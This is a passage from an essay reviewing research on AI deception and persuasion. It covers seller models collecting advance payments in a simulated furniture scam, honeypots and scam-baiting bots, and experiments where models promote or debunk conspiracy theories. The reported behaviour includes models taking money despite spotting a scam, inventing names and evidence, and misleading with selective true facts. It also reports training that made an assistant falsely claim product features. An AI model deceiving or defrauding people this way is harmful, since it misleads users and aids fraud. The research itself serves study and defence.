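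The models differed widely. Grok 4.7 refused every time, while Kimi K3 collected a payment in 99 of its 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually played the seller but agreed that the buyer could pay when the furniture arrived, and it collected an advance payment in only 25 conversations. A test that counted only refusals would have missed most of this protective behaviour. In 133 conversations, however, models playing the seller identified a possible scam in their reasoning or messages and took the money anyway.

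The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, so the 61 per cent is weak evidence of how many people would pay and better evidence of how readily the sellers go along with a fraud. The most useful result for defenders is that buyers who insisted on some proof of the seller's identity paid in 21 per cent of the conversations in which the seller went along with the fraud, compared with 87 to 92 per cent for the other buyers. Several seller models got past even this demand by inventing names and phone numbers.

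### How a decoy costs attackers time and gives them away

Phishing is hard to stop partly because the attacker needs only one person to click, while the defender has to block or survive every attempt. Decoys reverse this, because an intruder who touches just one can be detected. A honeypot is a decoy machine that looks worth attacking but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so activity on it is seldom a false alarm. It also wastes the intruder's time.

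Suppose a network has R real machines and D decoys, and an intruder who cannot tell them apart tries k machines at random. The chance of avoiding every decoy is

R/(R + D) × (R − 1)/(R + D − 1) × … , with k factors in all.

In a network of 50 real machines and 50 decoys, an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding the decoys on the first try, but only 12 per cent over three tries and less than 3 per cent over five. The defender does not have to know where the intruder will go next. The calculation fails if the intruder can spot the decoys, so researchers need to test the decoys on skilled people.

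*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa Study, a test of deception as a network defence. The analysis covers 123 of the participants, who were professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. About half also faced 50 decoys. The researchers told some participants in each half that there might be deception on the network. The decoys were crude. They answered a scan much as a real machine would, but every attack on them failed.

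Every participant who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Of their commands that named a particular machine, 52 per cent named a decoy. They aimed at an average of 23 real machines, compared with 32 for participants without decoys. Six of them copied valuable files, compared with 13 in the other half, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. *The Moonraker Study*, an earlier experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, similarly found that deception placed on individual machines stopped participants from completing a data theft.

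The decoys still worked when attackers were warned that there might be deception. Warned attackers who faced decoys set off their first alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those without a warning. They also aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys. Some had looked for the deception, and one wrote afterwards that they had wasted a lot of time on it.

Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warned group made less progress. It could also mean that the warning made people warier of the decoys, which would benefit the attacker. Still, only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

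Some participants received the warning when there were no decoys. A few blamed the imaginary deception for their failures, but the group's performance did not differ significantly from that of people with neither decoys nor a warning. The study therefore gives defenders little reason to announce decoys without installing any. It is also a limited guide to real attacks, because participants had only a day and did not risk arrest. A criminal with more time might learn to recognise such simple decoys.

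Decoys, like good bluffs in poker, can apparently still work after the defender has admitted to using them. These decoys required no skill at persuasion. Language models might make better ones, and *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) points to work on honeypots that use a model to keep an intruder engaged and collect information about the attack.

### Chatbots that pose as victims

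A scam-baiter is a human decoy who pretends to be a promising victim and keeps a scammer talking, which uses up time the scammer could have spent on a real victim. Early bots such as Lenny did this by playing recorded phrases over the phone. One scam-baiter interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) complains that scammers catch on to Lenny very quickly. The British phone company O2 has built a newer bot, Daisy, an AI "granny" based partly on recordings from a well-known scam-baiter.

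Language models hold a scammer's attention better than older scam-baiting systems. Bajaj and Edwards (2023), in *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, ran two ChatGPT-based baiters for a month and drew replies from over 250 real email fraudsters, who answered more often and for longer than they did with a control system. In *The Imitation Game* (2025), chatbots that mainly targeted video sex-chat scams engaged the other side 56 per cent of the time. The researchers read every message before it went out, which kept the bots from sending anything abusive but reduced the labour that automation saved.

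Bots that talk to scammers can also gather evidence. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that talks to romance-baiting scammers over long periods so that researchers can study their tactics. The system has to meet or dodge the demands that scammers make at set points in the conversation. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a large real-world deployment that emails approved replies to scammers. Researchers judge these systems partly by how often scammers reveal sensitive information, such as bank details.

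A baiter who always used the same delaying tactic would be easy to recognise, so *Game of Phones* (2026) treats the conversation as a two-player game. It compares a model's mix of tactics with the equilibrium mix, as one might check whether a poker player bluffs at the right rate.

Wasting scammers' time works best when their time is expensive. Suppose that a share f of a scammer's conversations are with bots, each conversation costs c, and a real target pays an amount G with probability p. The average profit per conversation is

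(1 − f)pG − c,

which falls to zero when f = 1 − c/(pG). If one real target in a hundred pays $35, then pG is 35 cents. A scammer who pays workers 20 cents per conversation would lose money once bots made up 43 per cent of them. At the 1.5 cents per conversation in Squire's test, the figure is 96 per cent. So if scammers automate too, baiting may end up as two programs wasting each other's electricity, although the defenders could still collect bank details. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes what happens in that situation as largely unexplored.

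Wasting a human scammer's time also raises a moral objection. According to Gressel and colleagues, many people who send romance-baiting messages are trafficking victims who face violence if they miss their quotas. A bot that keeps such a worker busy for a week protects the next target but may get the worker beaten. A bot that quickly extracts an account number and passes it to a bank or the police seems easier to defend.

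### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war has long limited how enemies may deceive each other. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a combatant who pretends to be wounded and then kills the person who comes to help.

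The same article permits ruses, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A dummy tank and a faked wound both create a false belief that may get someone killed, but a commander knows the enemy will try to mislead him about the battlefield and can allow for it. Faking a wound exploits a protection that every wounded soldier depends on. If it became common, soldiers would stop helping people who were really hurt.

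The boundary between lawful ruses and perfidy is not entirely settled. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, covers how the rule against perfidy applies to cyber operations. It quotes the US Defense Department's manual, which suggests that feigning a protected status may be lawful for some purposes, including capture.

Honeypots are on the permitted side by analogy as well as by name, since an intruder has no right to an accurate map of someone else's network. Some phishing tests are more doubtful. One of the San Diego emails concerned building evacuation, and about one in ten recipients clicked on it. If the test taught staff to hesitate over evacuation notices, it could endanger them in a real fire. An employer that followed the reasoning behind Article 37 would leave safety notices out of its tests, even though a criminal might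 use them. A scam-baiting bot should likewise avoid posing as a real charity or bank.

The analogy gives only a minimum standard, because employees can expect more honesty from their employer than soldiers can from their enemies. It is still useful for thinking about AI. The rule distinguishes deceptions by the trust they abuse and by what happens to the person deceived, not by the skill involved. A similar rule could therefore govern how people use the ability to deceive, but it could not settle whether developers should build it.

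### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Heiding and colleagues tested language models at both writing and detecting phishing emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25 per cent of 363 phishing emails without wrongly flagging any of 18 legitimate ones, but 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of legitimate emails would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 18, and an office would soon switch off a detector with that error rate.

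Even if the detector were that good in practice, it might not make phishing unprofitable. If 2.75 per cent of emails get through, an attacker has to send about 36 to deliver one. At Czybik and colleagues' cost of $0.03 per email and click rate of 10 per cent, the price of a click would rise from 30 cents to about $11. That would ruin a fraud that earns a few dollars from each victim, but not one that aims to break into a company. (The figures come from different emails and different models, so this is only a rough guide. An attacker with a short list of targets might also run out of people before getting through.)

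In 2024 Heiding and colleagues concluded that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they benefit defenders. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates but emphasises the models' "dual-use nature" and the promise of AI-powered defences. Both descriptions can be true, since a dual-use ability can still help attackers more than defenders.

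Attackers currently seem to gain more than defenders from sending people deceptive messages. They can try thousands of targets for a few cents each and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. In the best trial, equally deceptive messages from employers reduced clicking by 1.7 points. Cheap scam-baiting helps defenders now but will help less if scammers automate. The more promising protections against persuasive fraud do not involve deceiving anyone. They include filters, identity checks and limits on what one stolen password can open.

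Deception inside a network favours the defender, who controls what the intruder sees and can wait for the intruder to make one mistake. But the decoys that worked in the Tularosa Study were simple machines that could not hold a conversation, so their success is not a reason to want AI that is better at deceiving people.

This comparison is indirect, since none of these experiments gave the same model to both sides of a live fraud and compared their losses. Even if attackers have an advantage, withholding the ability to deceive would not necessarily remove that advantage. Refusals such as Grok's would make fraud harder for criminals who rely on commercial models, but not for those who run open models on their own computers. Blanket refusals would also deprive defenders of convincing bait and realistic examples for testing their filters.

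## The conspiracy-theory experiments: one model arguing both sides

In experiments on conspiracy theories, researchers can tell the same model to talk people into a theory or out of it and keep almost everything else the same. This comes closer to testing whether one skill serves both purposes than phishing experiments, which can't show this because attackers and defenders do different jobs. If the model does equally well in both directions, informing and misleading people may rely on the same ability.

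This research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk 2,190 people out of a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. The model responded to the evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because influential theories hold that such beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. The study did not test whether a model could talk people into conspiracy theories just as easily.

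### Promoting and debunking the same theories

Researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave reasons for believing and doubting it, and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to talk with a model that argued either for or against the theory, and asked for a second rating straight after the conversation. In the first two experiments, the model's instructions differed only in which side to argue. The researchers told the model to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert, and invent evidence if that helped.

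The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, had retrained to refuse as little as possible. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 13.6 points when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when debunking it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, so OpenAI's ordinary safeguards gave little protection. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also rated the model more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against did, and ended up trusting AI more.

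The 25.7-point gap between the two groups is more certain than its nearly equal split between promoting and debunking, because none of the four experiments included people who chatted about something unrelated. If taking part alone raised everyone's rating by 1 point, the true effects in the first experiment would be 12.6 points for promoting and 13.1 for debunking. Any such shift is probably small, since people who discussed an unrelated topic in a later debunking experiment moved by only 1.4 points.

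Promoting a conspiracy theory also doesn't always mean misleading someone. Many participants chose theories that the evidence clearly contradicts, such as the claim that the moon landings were faked. Others chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains an open question. The experiments therefore compare arguing for conspiracy theories with arguing against them, and only roughly compare falsehood with truth.

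### Where the truth had an advantage

Although the average effects were similar, debunking shifted 16 per cent of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for promoting. One possible reason is that a single fact can disprove a theory, whereas promoting one usually requires many hints.

Corrections worked too. After hearing the case for a conspiracy, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. They ended up believing the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

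The test was about as favourable to correction as it could be. The correction came last, within minutes, from a model that had the first model's exact statements and instructions. Nobody tested the opposite order, with a promoter following a debunker, so part of the reversal may be due to the debunker speaking second.

How sure people are to begin with probably matters more. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 reasoning questions with known answers. Participants answered, said how confident they were, and then discussed some of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which a language model disagreed with the participant and its earlier record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. From these they estimated how often the model would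 win people over:

| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, so the model argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |
| Right, so the model argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |

The truth had an advantage of 1 percentage point among people who were half sure and 17 points among people who were nearly certain. Confidence protected people much more when they were right than when they were wrong. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the conspiracy experiments, which admitted only people who were unsure, selected those among whom the truth has the smallest advantage. It would presumably be harder for a model to convince people of a theory they firmly and correctly reject.

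Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a quiz with cash rewards, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People working alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answers, accuracy rose by 12.2 points, to 82.4 per cent. Arguing for the wrong answers had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 15.1 points, to 55.1 per cent.

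But there were many more right answers for deceptive advice to spoil than wrong ones for honest advice to fix. Claude's honest advice removed about 41 per cent of the errors, while its deceptive advice removed about 22 per cent of the correct answers. For a second model, DeepSeek v3, the figures were 34 and 23 per cent. On this measure, honest advice was more effective than deceptive advice with both models, as one would expect if many quiz takers already knew the right answers.

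With each new question, the quiz takers also became about 1.6 points less likely to accept a wrong answer from Claude, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes on questions they knew. Their acceptance of right answers didn't fall significantly. Jones and colleagues found that participants came to trust a reliable model far more than an unreliable one when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. But when they didn't learn it, a model that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that had always been right. Someone asking about an unfamiliar conspiracy theory usually isn't told the correct answer afterwards either.

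### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third conspiracy experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence. They told it to still try to persuade, but always with accurate and truthful arguments. To check whether it had obeyed, they used one language model to split its replies into separate factual claims and another to search the web and score each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). They counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

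GPT-4o mostly followed its instructions, and only 5.9 per cent of the claims it made when promoting conspiracies were false. It now raised belief by 4.55 points, about a third of the increase achieved by the version without safeguards. Debunking still lowered belief by about 11 points. A debunker loses little by giving up lies, because plenty of accurate material is available for most of these theories.

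Part of the drop occurred because the model didn't really promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it started out in favour, then began giving accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. When the researchers compared only cases where the model would do as asked, promoting moved people about 3 points less than debunking, with a 95 per cent interval from almost zero to 6. So the truth seems to have kept some advantage when the model did as asked, but the evidence is thin.

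Models sometimes abandon a false position even when nobody has told them to be accurate. In one question used by Jones and colleagues, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, so it reaches half its final size on day 9. Models told to argue for day 5 gave up 54 per cent of the time, presumably because the claim is hard to defend for long without contradiction. This protection is unreliable, as GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. By then, however, the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and some others that often produced concessions.

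The test of the truth constraint has two weaknesses. It both added a demand for accuracy and removed the permission to invent, so it can't show which change mattered. The researchers also ran it as a separate experiment instead of randomly assigning people to a constrained or an unconstrained model, and its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second experiment. Still, the new participants responded to debunking about as much as the earlier ones had, so they weren't simply harder to persuade.

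### Misleading people with true statements

The constrained model still raised belief, and it seems to have done so mainly by paltering. Suppose a model is arguing that the moon landings were faked. It can truthfully point out that the American flag stands straight out in the photographs and that there is no wind on the Moon, and a fact-checker would pass both statements. It only has to leave out the horizontal rod that holds up the flag's top edge.

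A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that someone thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false, and that ten independent facts bear on it. Three of these facts are twice as likely to be found if the theory is true, and the other seven are twice as likely to be found if it is false. Someone who hears all ten should multiply the odds by

2³/2⁷ = 1/16,

which leaves a 6 per cent chance that the theory is true. Someone who hears only the first three should multiply the odds by 2³, or 8, which gives 89 per cent. All three facts are true and the listener has done the arithmetic correctly. The mistake was to treat them as a fair sample of the evidence.

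A rule about individual claims can't prevent this, because the problem is which claims the speaker selects. A listener who knows that the speaker is arguing for one side can make some allowance for it, as an experienced negotiator does when the other side states its limit, but she may not know what the speaker left out. The same example suggests why the constraint still helps, since it limits a palterer to three facts when a liar could invent more.

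GPT-4o used a lot of accurate material even when it was free to lie. In each of the three experiments, the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy theory by between 8 and 13 points.

A developer could forbid misleading statements as well as false ones, but would struggle to enforce the rule. When two of the researchers behind the reasoning questions coded the same conversations, they agreed less about misleading statements than about any other feature. Their agreement score was 0.36, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

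Models in that study seldom relied on paltering alone. When arguing for a wrong answer, they made a false statement in 94 per cent of conversations. Only 51 of all 3,563 conversations, including those with human advisers, contained a misleading statement but no false one. The game character that Starace and colleagues describe, by contrast, misled players almost entirely through true statements, so the balance between false statements and paltering seems to depend heavily on the setting. Requiring a model to say only true things makes paltering more important because it rules out false statements, which are the easier method.

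Ordinary training can also encourage paltering. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people like. In their tests, a model paltered if, for example, it praised an investment fund's strong past returns but left out its high risk. The training made paltering more frequent and more harmful.

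The training also led the assistant to state plain falsehoods more often. In a simulated shop, when the assistant could see that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there in 12 per cent of cases before training and 68 per cent afterwards. Liang and colleagues estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. Much newer models may respond differently to the same training, though rewarding a model for persuasion can also make it less accurate.

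### Which parts of the conversation do the work?

Like a manipulator, a debunking chatbot is patient, friendly and fluent, and it tailors what it says to the listener. If people were persuaded by these traits, a developer could hardly remove them and keep the benefit.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, participants began with an average belief of about 82 out of 100. These are the main results:

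| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

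Two changes to how the researchers measured belief also made little difference. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. Debunking therefore still worked after every change except the removal of factual argument.

The model without facts used stories and analogies, acknowledged people's feelings, and in 91 per cent of its opening messages asked them to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. None of this persuaded people very much. The model instructed to inform did much less to build rapport and was about as persuasive as the standard one. In this setting, a developer could apparently drop most of the emotional techniques without making the model much less persuasive.

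However, in most of these comparisons, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so friendliness might still add a few points. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources, precise details and reasoned argument, so the result can't show which of these mattered most. Nobody gave the same instruction to a model promoting a conspiracy. Emotional appeals may help a false theory more than they help its rebuttal, because a promoter has fewer accurate facts to use.

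Facts alone were also not enough in a harder case, where few were available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both times, talking with the model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. It also lowered belief more than a plain list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points after the first event and 6.5 after the second.

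Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on questions, appeals to reliable sources and arguments for caution. Pointing out that a suspicion goes beyond the evidence is still rational persuasion. But a conspiracy theorist can dwell on the same gaps in the evidence to suggest that somebody is hiding something.

### Newer models, and what people would post

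The fourth conspiracy experiment gave 1,272 participants one of four newer models with their normal safeguards. The models were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted conspiracies when asked to, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them. The same model lowered belief by 14.6 points in *Just the Facts*, so its refusal to promote conspiracies had not made it bad at debunking them.

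The researchers also asked participants to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Five language models rated each post's stance from 0 (against the conspiracy) to 100 (for it). If s is the stance and p the stated probability of sharing, the post's score was

(s − 50) × p.

A post with a stance of 80 and a 60 per cent chance of being shared would score 18, while an equally shareable post with a stance of 20 would score −18. Debunking had a large effect on what people would post publicly, while promoting had little. People may come to suspect that a theory is true without wanting their friends to see them endorse it. If real posts follow the same pattern, a model that promotes conspiracies would do less damage beyond its own users than its effect on belief suggests. But these people were only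 imagining a post, and a few enthusiastic sharers are enough to spread a theory.

### How far the results reach

The participants in the two-sided experiments were Americans from an online research panel, all using desktop or laptop computers, and mostly white and middle-aged. They had chosen to take part in a survey and knew they were talking to an AI, unlike a person who meets a disguised chatbot in a forum full of believers. The models tested are no longer the newest, and their successors may be more persuasive, more likely to refuse, or both.

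The main ratings came immediately after the conversation, when some people may have changed their answers out of politeness. The two-month result from 2024 makes this less of a worry for debunking. There is no similar result for promoting conspiracy theories, because leaving people misled for two months would be hard to justify and the researchers had to correct the false beliefs before participants left. Effects that are equal right after the conversation could therefore be very unequal a year later, in either direction.

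Even for debunking, the evidence that the benefit carries over to later events is mixed. People who had talked to the debunking model after the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second attempt two months later. When Costello and colleagues tested the model after Kirk's death, they found no significant effect of the conversation on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, but slightly lower belief in conspiracies generally.

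### One skill or two?

Developers and users can change how these models behave. A revised prompt made GPT-4o about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 declined most requests to promote them. Neither result shows that the models had lost the skill. GPT-4o promoted theories very well when it was allowed to lie, and FAR.AI's version shows that retraining can remove a model's refusals while leaving its abilities intact. The experiments did not include a version of GPT-5.2 retrained this way. Unless the developer builds the truth constraint in through training, anyone who writes a model's instructions can leave it out, so it mainly restrains people who want the model to be honest.

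The skills needed to promote and debunk conspiracy theories probably overlap a great deal. Equal success at both doesn't prove this, since two separate skills could happen to be equally strong. But to reassure someone troubled by the photographs of the flag, a debunker has to know why they look suspicious and which missing detail explains them. Someone who wants to mislead with true statements needs the same knowledge, but leaves the detail out. If a developer managed to erase that knowledge from a model, the model would probably become worse at debunking.

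These experiments provide better evidence about deception than about manipulation. A model that invents a document or leaves out the rod in the flag still gives its listener reasons to weigh. In Cohen's terms, it gives her false or partial information without necessarily interfering with how she judges it. The model that had to argue without facts comes closest to testing influence that bypasses reasoning, and it was arguing for the truth.

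## Training models to persuade: what improves and what it costs

The models in the conspiracy experiments had no special training in persuasion. Training a model to persuade lets researchers see what else changes as it gets better at changing minds. In the largest experiments, the more persuasive models mostly stated more facts, or things that sounded like facts. If they had mainly learned to flatter or frighten people, a developer could hope to remove those habits and keep the rest.

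### More claims, true and false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one issue from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their ratings with a control group's. Talking with a model changed ratings 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message from it, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

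The researchers varied the features that people had suspected of making AI persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Picking replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 points |
| Imitating 9,270 persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3 points, not significant |
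| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 points |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the researchers would expect to gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Limiting the size of models would therefore not prevent them from being persuasive.

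Tailoring arguments to the listener had little effect, although people often fear this most about political AI. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation between the versions tested. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. A search-enabled model checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

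With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across the whole study. These conversations therefore contained roughly three times as many accurate claims as the study average and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

### How falsehoods get in without being asked for

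The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

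A simple model shows how training could still favour them. Suppose a model knows ten solid facts that support its side, and every claim it makes, true or false, moves the listener by 0.3 points. It gains 3 points by stating the ten facts, and 6 points if it adds ten more claims that it half remembers or invents. Now suppose that its reward in training is

R = 0.3N − cF,

where N is the number of claims, F is the number of false ones and c is a penalty for each falsehood. If the training rewards only changed minds, c is zero and the model does best by continuing to add claims after it has run out of facts. It does better to stop at ten only if c is greater than 0.3. Nobody has to want the model to lie, because it is enough that nobody penalises it for doing so. (In reality, the hundredth claim would surely persuade less than the tenth.)

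El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found something similar when they trained two small models to win over an audience. The models wrote competing advertisements, campaign statements or social media posts. Simulated people, played by another model, chose the ones they preferred, and the models learned to write more like the winners. The models were told to stay truthful, but in 18 of 20 comparisons, problems such as false claims or inflammatory rhetoric were more common after training than before.

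The absolute rates were mostly low. The share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. One of the training methods raised the share of the same model's advertisements that misrepresented products from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, but barely changed its win rate. In one exception, the other model's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, which suggests that competing for an audience does not always make a model less accurate.

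Some kinds of training can also improve accuracy. In the UK experiments, imitating successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without changing how persuasive the models were. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, by Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), describes a program that must trace each substantive claim to a database of over three million quotations from real debates. Five debate coaches rated its arguments higher than human ones for both quality (4.32 against 3.65 out of 5) and factual accuracy (4.45 against 3.98). They judged only three arguments of each kind at a time, so this is only weak evidence that a model can be both persuasive and accurate if it has to show its sources.

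### Out-arguing champion debaters

If models persuade mainly by making many claims, slowing them down should cost them much of their advantage over people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported a study that tested this. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Three of the four experiments concerned British policy proposals. These are the average effects of the human persuaders on people's opinions, and the AI's lead over them:

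| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost.

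The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

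Much of the advantage therefore comes from finding and using information quickly. A model needs the same ability to explain a medical result or a tenancy agreement, so developers would not want to remove it.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters made only about five per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI, but were just as persuasive, so each of their claims evidently had more effect.

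Speed may also help for a less innocent reason, which is that a listener who receives 300 words at once may give up checking them, much as the car buyer stops thinking when she hears that a rival is coming at four. If so, some of the AI's advantage would be manipulation, even if every claim were true. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. This comparison is not very precise, however, because both effects shrank so much. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

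Listeners did little to supply the missing penalty for falsehoods, which they could have done by distrusting inaccurate speakers. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers offered people a £1 bonus and the chance to give some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while an AI instructed to explain what donations achieve increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

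Getting people to act may take a different skill from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. A developer who measured only changes in opinion could fail to notice that a model is unusually good at getting people to act.

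### Why an opponent changes the result

In all these experiments, listeners heard only one side. The results differ when two equally skilled models argue against each other. Researchers proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with language models. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for different answers. In other trials, a single model, acting as an adviser, argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with an adviser and 88 per cent with a debate.

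The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keep the one that seemed most likely to convince a judge. Judges found the truth more often as the debaters became more persuasive, but they did worse as the lone adviser became more persuasive.

The difference follows from the structure. Suppose that judges accept a lone adviser's answer with probability t when it is right and f when it is wrong. If each happens half the time, the judges are correct with probability

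(t + 1 − f)/2.

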